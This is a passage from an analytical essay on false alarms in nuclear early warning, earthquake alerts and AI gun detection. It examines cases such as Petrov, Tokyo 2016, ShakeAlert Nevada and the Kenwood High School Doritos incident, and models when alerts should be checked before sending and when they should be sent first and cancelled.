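Podvig also doubts that war was close. In his view, the Soviet Union planned to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever survived, rather than launch as soon as it detected an attack, as the popular story assumes. An alarm could at most have led the General Staff to issue a preliminary command, which prepared the forces for launch. The Soviet Union would not have launched its missiles until nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. At least three levels of command stood between Petrov's bunker and the decision to launch, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised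 the error. He still admires Petrov, who could not have known how things would turn out and needed courage to contradict a computer system that its designers were proud of.

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* takes the opposite view, arguing that a different officer, or an AI system, might have taken the five missiles for an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership, and that this might have led to a nuclear strike. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, called the incident the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. The former KGB general Oleg Kalugin thought a confirmed warning could have persuaded frightened leaders to attack first. US-Soviet relations were very bad that month, after Soviet pilots shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September.

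Podvig disputes Brookings' assumption that Soviet doctrine probably called for immediate retaliation. His account of the procedure is much more specific, so his conclusion that the alarm would not have triggered a launch by itself is more convincing. But we cannot infer from the procedure what frightened leaders would have done outside it, which was Kalugin's concern. Petrov's call probably did not prevent a nuclear war that night, though it may have reduced a small risk of one.

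### An AI adviser that argues for a false alarm

Armed forces are now considering AI for the work that NORAD's analysts and Petrov did. In September 2026 the US Space Force retired the last of the infrared warning satellites that the US military had used since the 1970s (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*), and it is preparing to replace them. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) lists several ways AI could help. It could use an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks, compare an infrared signal with those of known missiles, or detect when a sensor is behaving strangely. Northrop Grumman was already developing software for the first task in 2024.

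Sankaran goes further and proposes an AI adviser that would look for evidence that a warning is false and present it to decision makers. He argues that the existing system already detects and tracks missiles quickly, but leaves leaders with little to do except endorse the sensor data. The adviser would give them an explicit case for restraint when fear of an attack was strongest. He suggests training it on past false alarms.

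There are records of many false alarms but none of a real nuclear attack. Suppose the adviser recognises 99% of false alarms. If it would also label 1% of real attacks as false, its verdict of "false" divides the odds of an attack by 99. If it would label 30% of them as false, the verdict divides the odds by only about three. Developers can estimate how often the adviser recognises false alarms, but they can measure its mistakes on attacks only with simulations, which depend on their own assumptions about what an attack would look like. An enemy who knew about the adviser could also try to make an attack resemble a false alarm.

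Messmer fears errors in both directions. Because so little data exist from nuclear crises, an AI system could misread or miss the signals of a real one. It could also report an attack that is not happening, and officers might not have enough time or information to challenge the report. *Out of the Loop Again* describes the more hopeful possibility that AI could reduce both false alarms and misses if it used information that existing systems ignore.

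In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a US intelligence report warned that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. CNN revealed that the warning was false in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An analyst had used a large language model to generate the report, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). Geo News reported that officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation.

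This was not a missile warning, and *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the story to four anonymous sources. The published accounts do not make clear how much of the error came from the model and how much from the analyst. But the report circulated widely in the US military before anyone caught the mistake, so most recipients evidently either could not check it or did not.

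### When nobody knows how the display was produced

In late 2024, the US and Chinese presidents agreed that AI should never decide to launch nuclear weapons. The agreement leaves open how much AI may shape the information people use to decide. Podvig argues that keeping a person in charge guarantees little by itself. In June 1980, the officers had sensor data showing no attack was under way, yet they still gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers. He asks what they would have done with a polished assessment from an advanced AI system. They could have phoned NORAD, but the call might not have helped if NORAD didn't know how the system had produced the assessment either.

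*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a Pentagon request for software that combines radar, satellite imagery, video and intelligence reports into "confidence-scored alerts", preferably within two seconds and at most five. The score adds context and could be more useful than a bare alarm, but an officer who sees only the score cannot tell whether it rests on two kinds of sensor or on one sensor and a mistaken report. The software is also supposed to feed automated workflows, where the next machine may act on the score before anyone looks at it.

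Showing all the underlying data would not solve the problem either. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm decision makers with information in a crisis. A display could instead show a few separate results, such as whether the satellites detect a launch, whether the radars are tracking anything, and whether the radars should be able to detect a missile yet. An officer who had both the combined score and the radar display would also need to know that the score already included the radar data, or they would count the same evidence twice.

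The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every country with nuclear weapons to review its systems for dangers of this kind. A useful test would be to insert a false attack into the AI system's output, as the faulty chip did to NORAD's messages, and see whether the officers who receive it can tell from another source that it is false.

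## Whether there is time to check and a way to take an alert back

In June 1980, officers at Strategic Air Command had time to phone NORAD before doing anything irreversible. An earthquake warning system has only seconds, so every check uses up part of the warning time. The system can instead send an alert at once and cancel it if it proves false. That works only if the cancellation arrives before people have done serious harm and reaches everyone who received the alert.

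### Estimating an earthquake's size in seconds

An earthquake sends out a fairly weak P-wave at roughly 6 kilometres per second and a more damaging S-wave at roughly 3.5. Sensors near the source detect the P-wave, and an alert can then reach distant places before the S-wave does. If the alert goes out eight seconds after the earthquake starts, a town 100 kilometres away gets about 21 seconds of warning.

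Most systems work in four steps.

1. Several stations record when the P-wave arrives, and the differences between these times show where the earthquake started.
2. The software estimates the magnitude from the strength of the first waves, adjusted for distance.
3. An equation based on past earthquakes converts the magnitude and distance into the shaking to expect at each place.
4. The system alerts the places where the expected shaking exceeds a threshold.

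In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) note that nobody has time to approve an alert before it goes out. Magnitude is especially hard to estimate quickly because a large earthquake can keep growing for tens of seconds, and its beginning may look like that of a smaller one.

Waiting for more data does the most harm near the source, where the shaking is strongest. Suppose a system could send an alert two seconds after an earthquake starts. The S-wave has spread 7 kilometres by then, ignoring depth. If the system waits four more seconds, the S-wave will have spread 21 kilometres, and the area that gets no warning will be nine times as large.

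In return, waiting for more stations prevents many false alarms. Suppose a region has ten stations, and each reacts to something other than an earthquake about once a day. If one station can trigger an alert, the region gets about ten false alarms a day. If two must react within ten seconds of each other, it gets about one every three months. If three must, it gets less than one every 500 years. These figures hold only if the stations' errors are independent.

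### One faulty station near Tokyo

Just after 5 p.m. on 1 August 2016, the Japan Meteorological Agency forecast a magnitude 9.1 earthquake near Futtsu, across the bay from Tokyo, with shaking at the top of Japan's intensity scale. The agency's notice from the same day, *平成28年8月1日17時09分頃に発表した緊急地震速報（予報）について* (2016), attributes the forecast to noise at a single station. The surrounding stations recorded no shaking, and the agency cancelled the forecast after 15 seconds.

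The agency issues two kinds of message. A "forecast" can be based on data from one station and goes to businesses, which use it, for example, to stop factory machinery quickly. A "warning" to the public requires shaking at two or more stations, so the agency never issued one for this false earthquake.

Users of a smartphone app called Yurekuru still received an alert for a magnitude 9.1 earthquake, Rappler reported, while users of similar apps received none. An agency spokesman said the cancellation had not reached some app operators in time. Macau Daily Times' *False alert of massive earthquake triggers panic* (2016) describes a brief panic and disruption to some trains.

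The cause was a faulty power supply, which made the station's readings jump. In its notice on the cause, *平成28年8月1日に発表した緊急地震速報（予報）の原因等について* (2016), the Japan Meteorological Agency said it had stopped using all 15 stations that needed the same repair. It warned that the system might now take up to about four seconds longer to detect a shallow earthquake near one of them. The S-wave travels about 14 kilometres in that time.

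The agency also planned two checks that cause almost no delay. According to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *緊急地震速報（予報）の誤情報の発表への対処策について* (2016), a press release from later that month, the software would discard physically impossible readings and cap the magnitude it could estimate. The cap has to be high because Japan had a real earthquake of about magnitude 9 in 2011. The agency kept the one-station forecasts for businesses that value speed and accept the risk, but recommended that forecasts for the public use several stations.

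Requiring two stations does not help when the shaking is real but the software misjudges where it started. BloombergQuint's *‘Overstated Magnitude’ Caused Quake Alert That Set Tokyo on Edge* describes a later public warning for a magnitude 5.8 earthquake off the coast. The system misplaced the earthquake by about 450 kilometres and overestimated its size as a result. The warning covered Tokyo and 14 other prefectures, home to about half of Japan's population, and halted trains in the capital for hours, although nobody there felt any shaking.

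### Five stations in Nevada

At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the warning system for the US West Coast, sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The alert reached people as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, and members of Congress asked for an explanation in a letter, *USGS Earthquake Alert Inquiry* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). A ShakeAlert official told KQED that the system had sometimes alerted too many people before, but had never sent a completely false alert caused by something in the field.

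The US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs the system, gave its preliminary findings in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). The software had misinterpreted data from five stations as an earthquake. Three stations gave false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the data centres, a fourth had a broken seismometer, and a fifth, in a built-up area, picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals were not sufficient.

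Three of the stations shared one fault, so the five readings had only three separate causes. A rule that required stations on different communication links would have given less weight to those three. It would add no delay where stations on different links are equally close, but it could add several seconds elsewhere. The USGS says it is changing how the software recognises false triggers while keeping detection extremely fast.

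USGS staff checked the data only after the alert had gone out, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). They then removed the earthquake from the agency's web pages, and ShakeAlert posted a cancellation on X, reproduced in FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* (2025). One Nevada county asked residents not to call the emergency number, according to 2 News Nevada (2025). People who had taken cover had little need for these messages, because the lack of shaking would have shown them within a minute or two that the alert was wrong.

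### Phones as earthquake sensors

Google uses Android phones as sensors, mainly for countries without a good network of seismic stations. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) explains that a phone lying still can detect the P-wave with the sensor it uses to rotate its screen. The phone sends a signal and its rough location to a server, which looks for the same pattern from many phones. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 312 detections a month over three years.

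Signals from many phones are not always independent evidence of an earthquake, because something else can shake them all at once. Ars Technica's *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (2025) reports a handful of false alarms, including two caused by thunderstorms and one caused by a mass notification that made phones vibrate.

The system also underestimated two powerful earthquakes in Turkey in 2023, the larger of magnitude 7.8, according to Semafor's *Google harnesses Android to track earthquakes* (2025). Minson and colleagues cite a relationship in which shaking roughly doubles with each unit of magnitude. An estimate two units too low therefore predicts only about a quarter of the real shaking, and the system will warn too small an area.

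Such an underestimate can also mean that people in serious danger receive only the quieter of Google's two alerts. The system sends a "BeAware" notification for light shaking and a "TakeAction" alert, which fills the screen and plays a loud sound, for stronger shaking.

The typical error in the first magnitude estimate has since fallen from 0.50 to 0.25. When a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck Turkey in April 2025, the system detected it in 5.31 seconds and alerted over 16 million people, according to Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*. They report that 99% of the alerts were correct. This is good evidence that the system works for moderate earthquakes, but little evidence of how it would handle another of magnitude 7.8.

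In a survey attached to the alerts, 79% of respondents who had felt no shaking still found the alert very helpful. People who answered may have been more favourable than those who didn't, but the result shows no sign of a strong cry-wolf effect.

### The best threshold is low when the response is cheap

Minson and colleagues simulated ten million earthquakes across California to study how well a warning system could work if it knew an earthquake's final size and location immediately. Even such a system makes mistakes, because the shaking at a given place typically differs from the prediction by a factor of up to two.

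In one example, they defined damaging shaking as acceleration above 20% of gravity. Sending an alert only when the predicted shaking exceeds that level, which means the chance of damage is at least 50%, catches only 28% of damaging earthquakes. It misses the others largely because small earthquakes are so much more common than large ones that most damaging shaking comes from earthquakes that shake a place unusually hard for their size.

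The best threshold depends on $r$, the cost of the preventable damage divided by the cost of acting on an alert. Minson and colleagues calculate the share of preventable losses that a warning system saves as

$$\text{saving} = \frac{1-\dfrac{f+1}{r}}{m+1}$$

Here $f$ and $m$ are the numbers of false alerts and missed earthquakes per correct alert. The last two columns of the table show this formula applied to their results.

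| Lowest chance of damage that triggers an alert | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Saving if $r=100$ | Saving if $r=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% |
| 5% | about 84% | 79% | 80% | about 4% |

Getting under a desk takes a few seconds and can prevent a serious injury, so $r$ is large and people should accept many false alerts. A printing firm that loses \$200 by stopping its presses and \$1,000 if they jam has an $r$ of 5, so it should stop them when the chance of a jam is above $1/r$, or 20%. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than \$250 million, so Minson and colleagues doubt that an earthquake alert justifies one.

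In an earlier paper, *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) found that low thresholds also give longer warnings. There is therefore a strong case for sending weak alerts when responding takes little effort or money, as long as people keep responding. The formula treats every false alert as equally harmful and leaves out any loss of trust. According to PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms*, a good chance of catching earthquakes that occur twice a decade would mean about four false warnings a decade, which seems too few for most people to lose patience.

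### A cancelled gun alert that still brought armed police

A false gun alert can send armed police to a school, which is more dangerous than people sheltering under tables, the usual response to a false earthquake alert. Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches security camera images for guns. On 20 October 2025, the software flagged a student holding a bag of Doritos crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland.

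Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) sets out the intended procedure, in which someone checks each alert before police are called. Trained staff in the school safety department look at the image, then either validate the alert and call the police or cancel it. Other staff receive the alerts and cancellations only for awareness.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
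|---|---|
| 7:04 | Omnilert's system sends the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, who calls the local police precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The check therefore took about two minutes and gave the right answer. The principal passed on the alert 11 minutes later without knowing it had been cancelled. The Baltimore Banner describes the investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. Fifteen people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook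 the text announcing the cancellation.

The principal tried to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who said they had already cleared the school grounds. The inspector general could not confirm that staff had attended training on the system, because nobody supplied attendance records.

Four current and former students sued in November 2026. The defendants include the school district, the police department and the company (CBS News, 2026, *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*). The complaint accuses school officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols" against false alerts (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, says the case raises questions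 about the accuracy of the technology such companies sell.

The complaint adds other allegations, which no court has tested. According to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), it alleges that the software gave the object a 90% confidence score and that Omnilert's own reviewers saw the image and forwarded it. The principal allegedly sent a screenshot of the footage to the resource officer, who forwarded it to police. Officers then allegedly arrived with guns drawn, ordered the students to their knees, and handcuffed and searched them.

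If the score was 90%, it was probably a poor guide to the chance of a gun. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to police. That figure covers alerts with every score, and some alerts that didn't require a call may have shown real guns, such as a police officer's. But the gap between 1% and 90% is too large to treat the score as the probability of a gun.

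A stricter threshold would reduce false alerts but could miss more guns. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reports a lawsuit alleging that Omnilert's system failed to detect a handgun before a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025. Checking alerts quickly and cancelling the false ones is therefore better than just raising the threshold, provided the cancellations work.

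### Why cancellations get lost

In both Tokyo and Baltimore County, the alert reached people whom the cancellation did not reach in time. In Tokyo, app operators passed a forecast on to their users, and some of them did not receive the cancellation in time. At Kenwood, the cancellation went out by text to those who had received the alert, but the officers who came to the school were responding to a separate report. By then the message had become "a suspicious person with a weapon", with no mention of the camera software, the blurry evidence or the safety department's decision.

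A screenshot makes the problem worse because it doesn't update when the alert is cancelled. A link to a page that shows "cancelled" across the image would be safer. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, which could help if the app shows the cancellation on the alert itself.

The number of recipients matters too. If each one has an independent chance $q$ of missing a cancellation, the chance that at least one of $n$ people still believes the alert is

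$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each recipient has a 2% chance of missing a cancellation, the chance that at least one misses it is 6% with three recipients and 26% with 15. Most people who miss a cancellation will do nothing, but among thousands of alerts a few are likely to act. The inspector general also asked the school system to review how many people receive alerts. Fewer recipients would mean fewer mistakes, but a principal who did not receive a real alert might be slower to lock the doors.

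In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, the students' lawyers propose that the police dispatch system log cancellations automatically, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers, and that officers be told when a call came from an AI alert. These measures would have caught the Kenwood error even if the principal had missed the text, because the alert had been cancelled 11 minutes before the principal reported it.

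### Holding an alert or sending it first

Three quantities determine whether a system should hold an alert for a check or send it at once and cancel it if necessary.

| Possible response | Time for a check | Harm from acting on a false alert | Effect of a cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People take cover from an earthquake | Seconds at most | Usually slight | Small, since people soon notice that nothing is shaking |
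| A factory stops its machines | Seconds at most | Some lost production | Lets the factory restart sooner |
| A city stops its trains | Seconds at most | Delays that can last hours | Lets trains restart sooner, after any safety checks |
| Police go to a school | About two minutes at Kenwood | Armed officers may confront children | Can stop the response if it reaches the officers first |

A simple model shows how these quantities interact. Let $p$ be the chance that an alert is real and $D$ the harm from delaying the response to a real event while someone checks. Let $H_1$ be the harm a false alert does before its cancellation, $u$ the chance that the cancellation fails to stop the response, and $H_2$ the further harm if it does. Assuming that the check is always right, sending first is better when

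$$p\,D > (1-p)\,(H_1+u\,H_2)$$

Checking an earthquake alert would often take longer than the warning lasts, so $D$ is nearly all of the preventable damage. If that damage is 100 times as bad as the inconvenience of taking cover and the chance of damage is 5%, the left side is 5 and the right side is at most about 1, so the system should send the alert.

Suppose that the probability $p$ that a gun alert is correct is 1%, and that the harm is 1 for a mistaken armed confrontation, 20 for a two-minute delay in a real shooting, and 0.05 for a patrol car's wasted journey. Sending police first is then better than holding the alert only if the cancellation fails less than about 15% of the time. If a mistaken confrontation is ten times as harmful, that limit falls to about 1.5%.

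A faster check can also change whether the alert should be held. If staff could check the image in 20 seconds, and the harm from delay fell in proportion, holding the alert would be better even if cancellations never failed, because the wasted journeys alone would outweigh the benefit of starting earlier.

Either design could have worked at Kenwood. Police arrived six minutes after the principal's report. At that speed, officers sent at 7:04 would have arrived at about 7:10, leaving about four minutes after the cancellation to turn them back. Under the design the school system used, officers should not have set out at all. The alert reached the police because the system also sent it, unchecked, to people who could call them directly.

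The students' lawyers suggest that designated reviewers must agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That is sensible for a report based only on the image from the cancelled alert. But a principal who sees a gun in a student's hand has new evidence and should be able to call the police without waiting for the reviewers.
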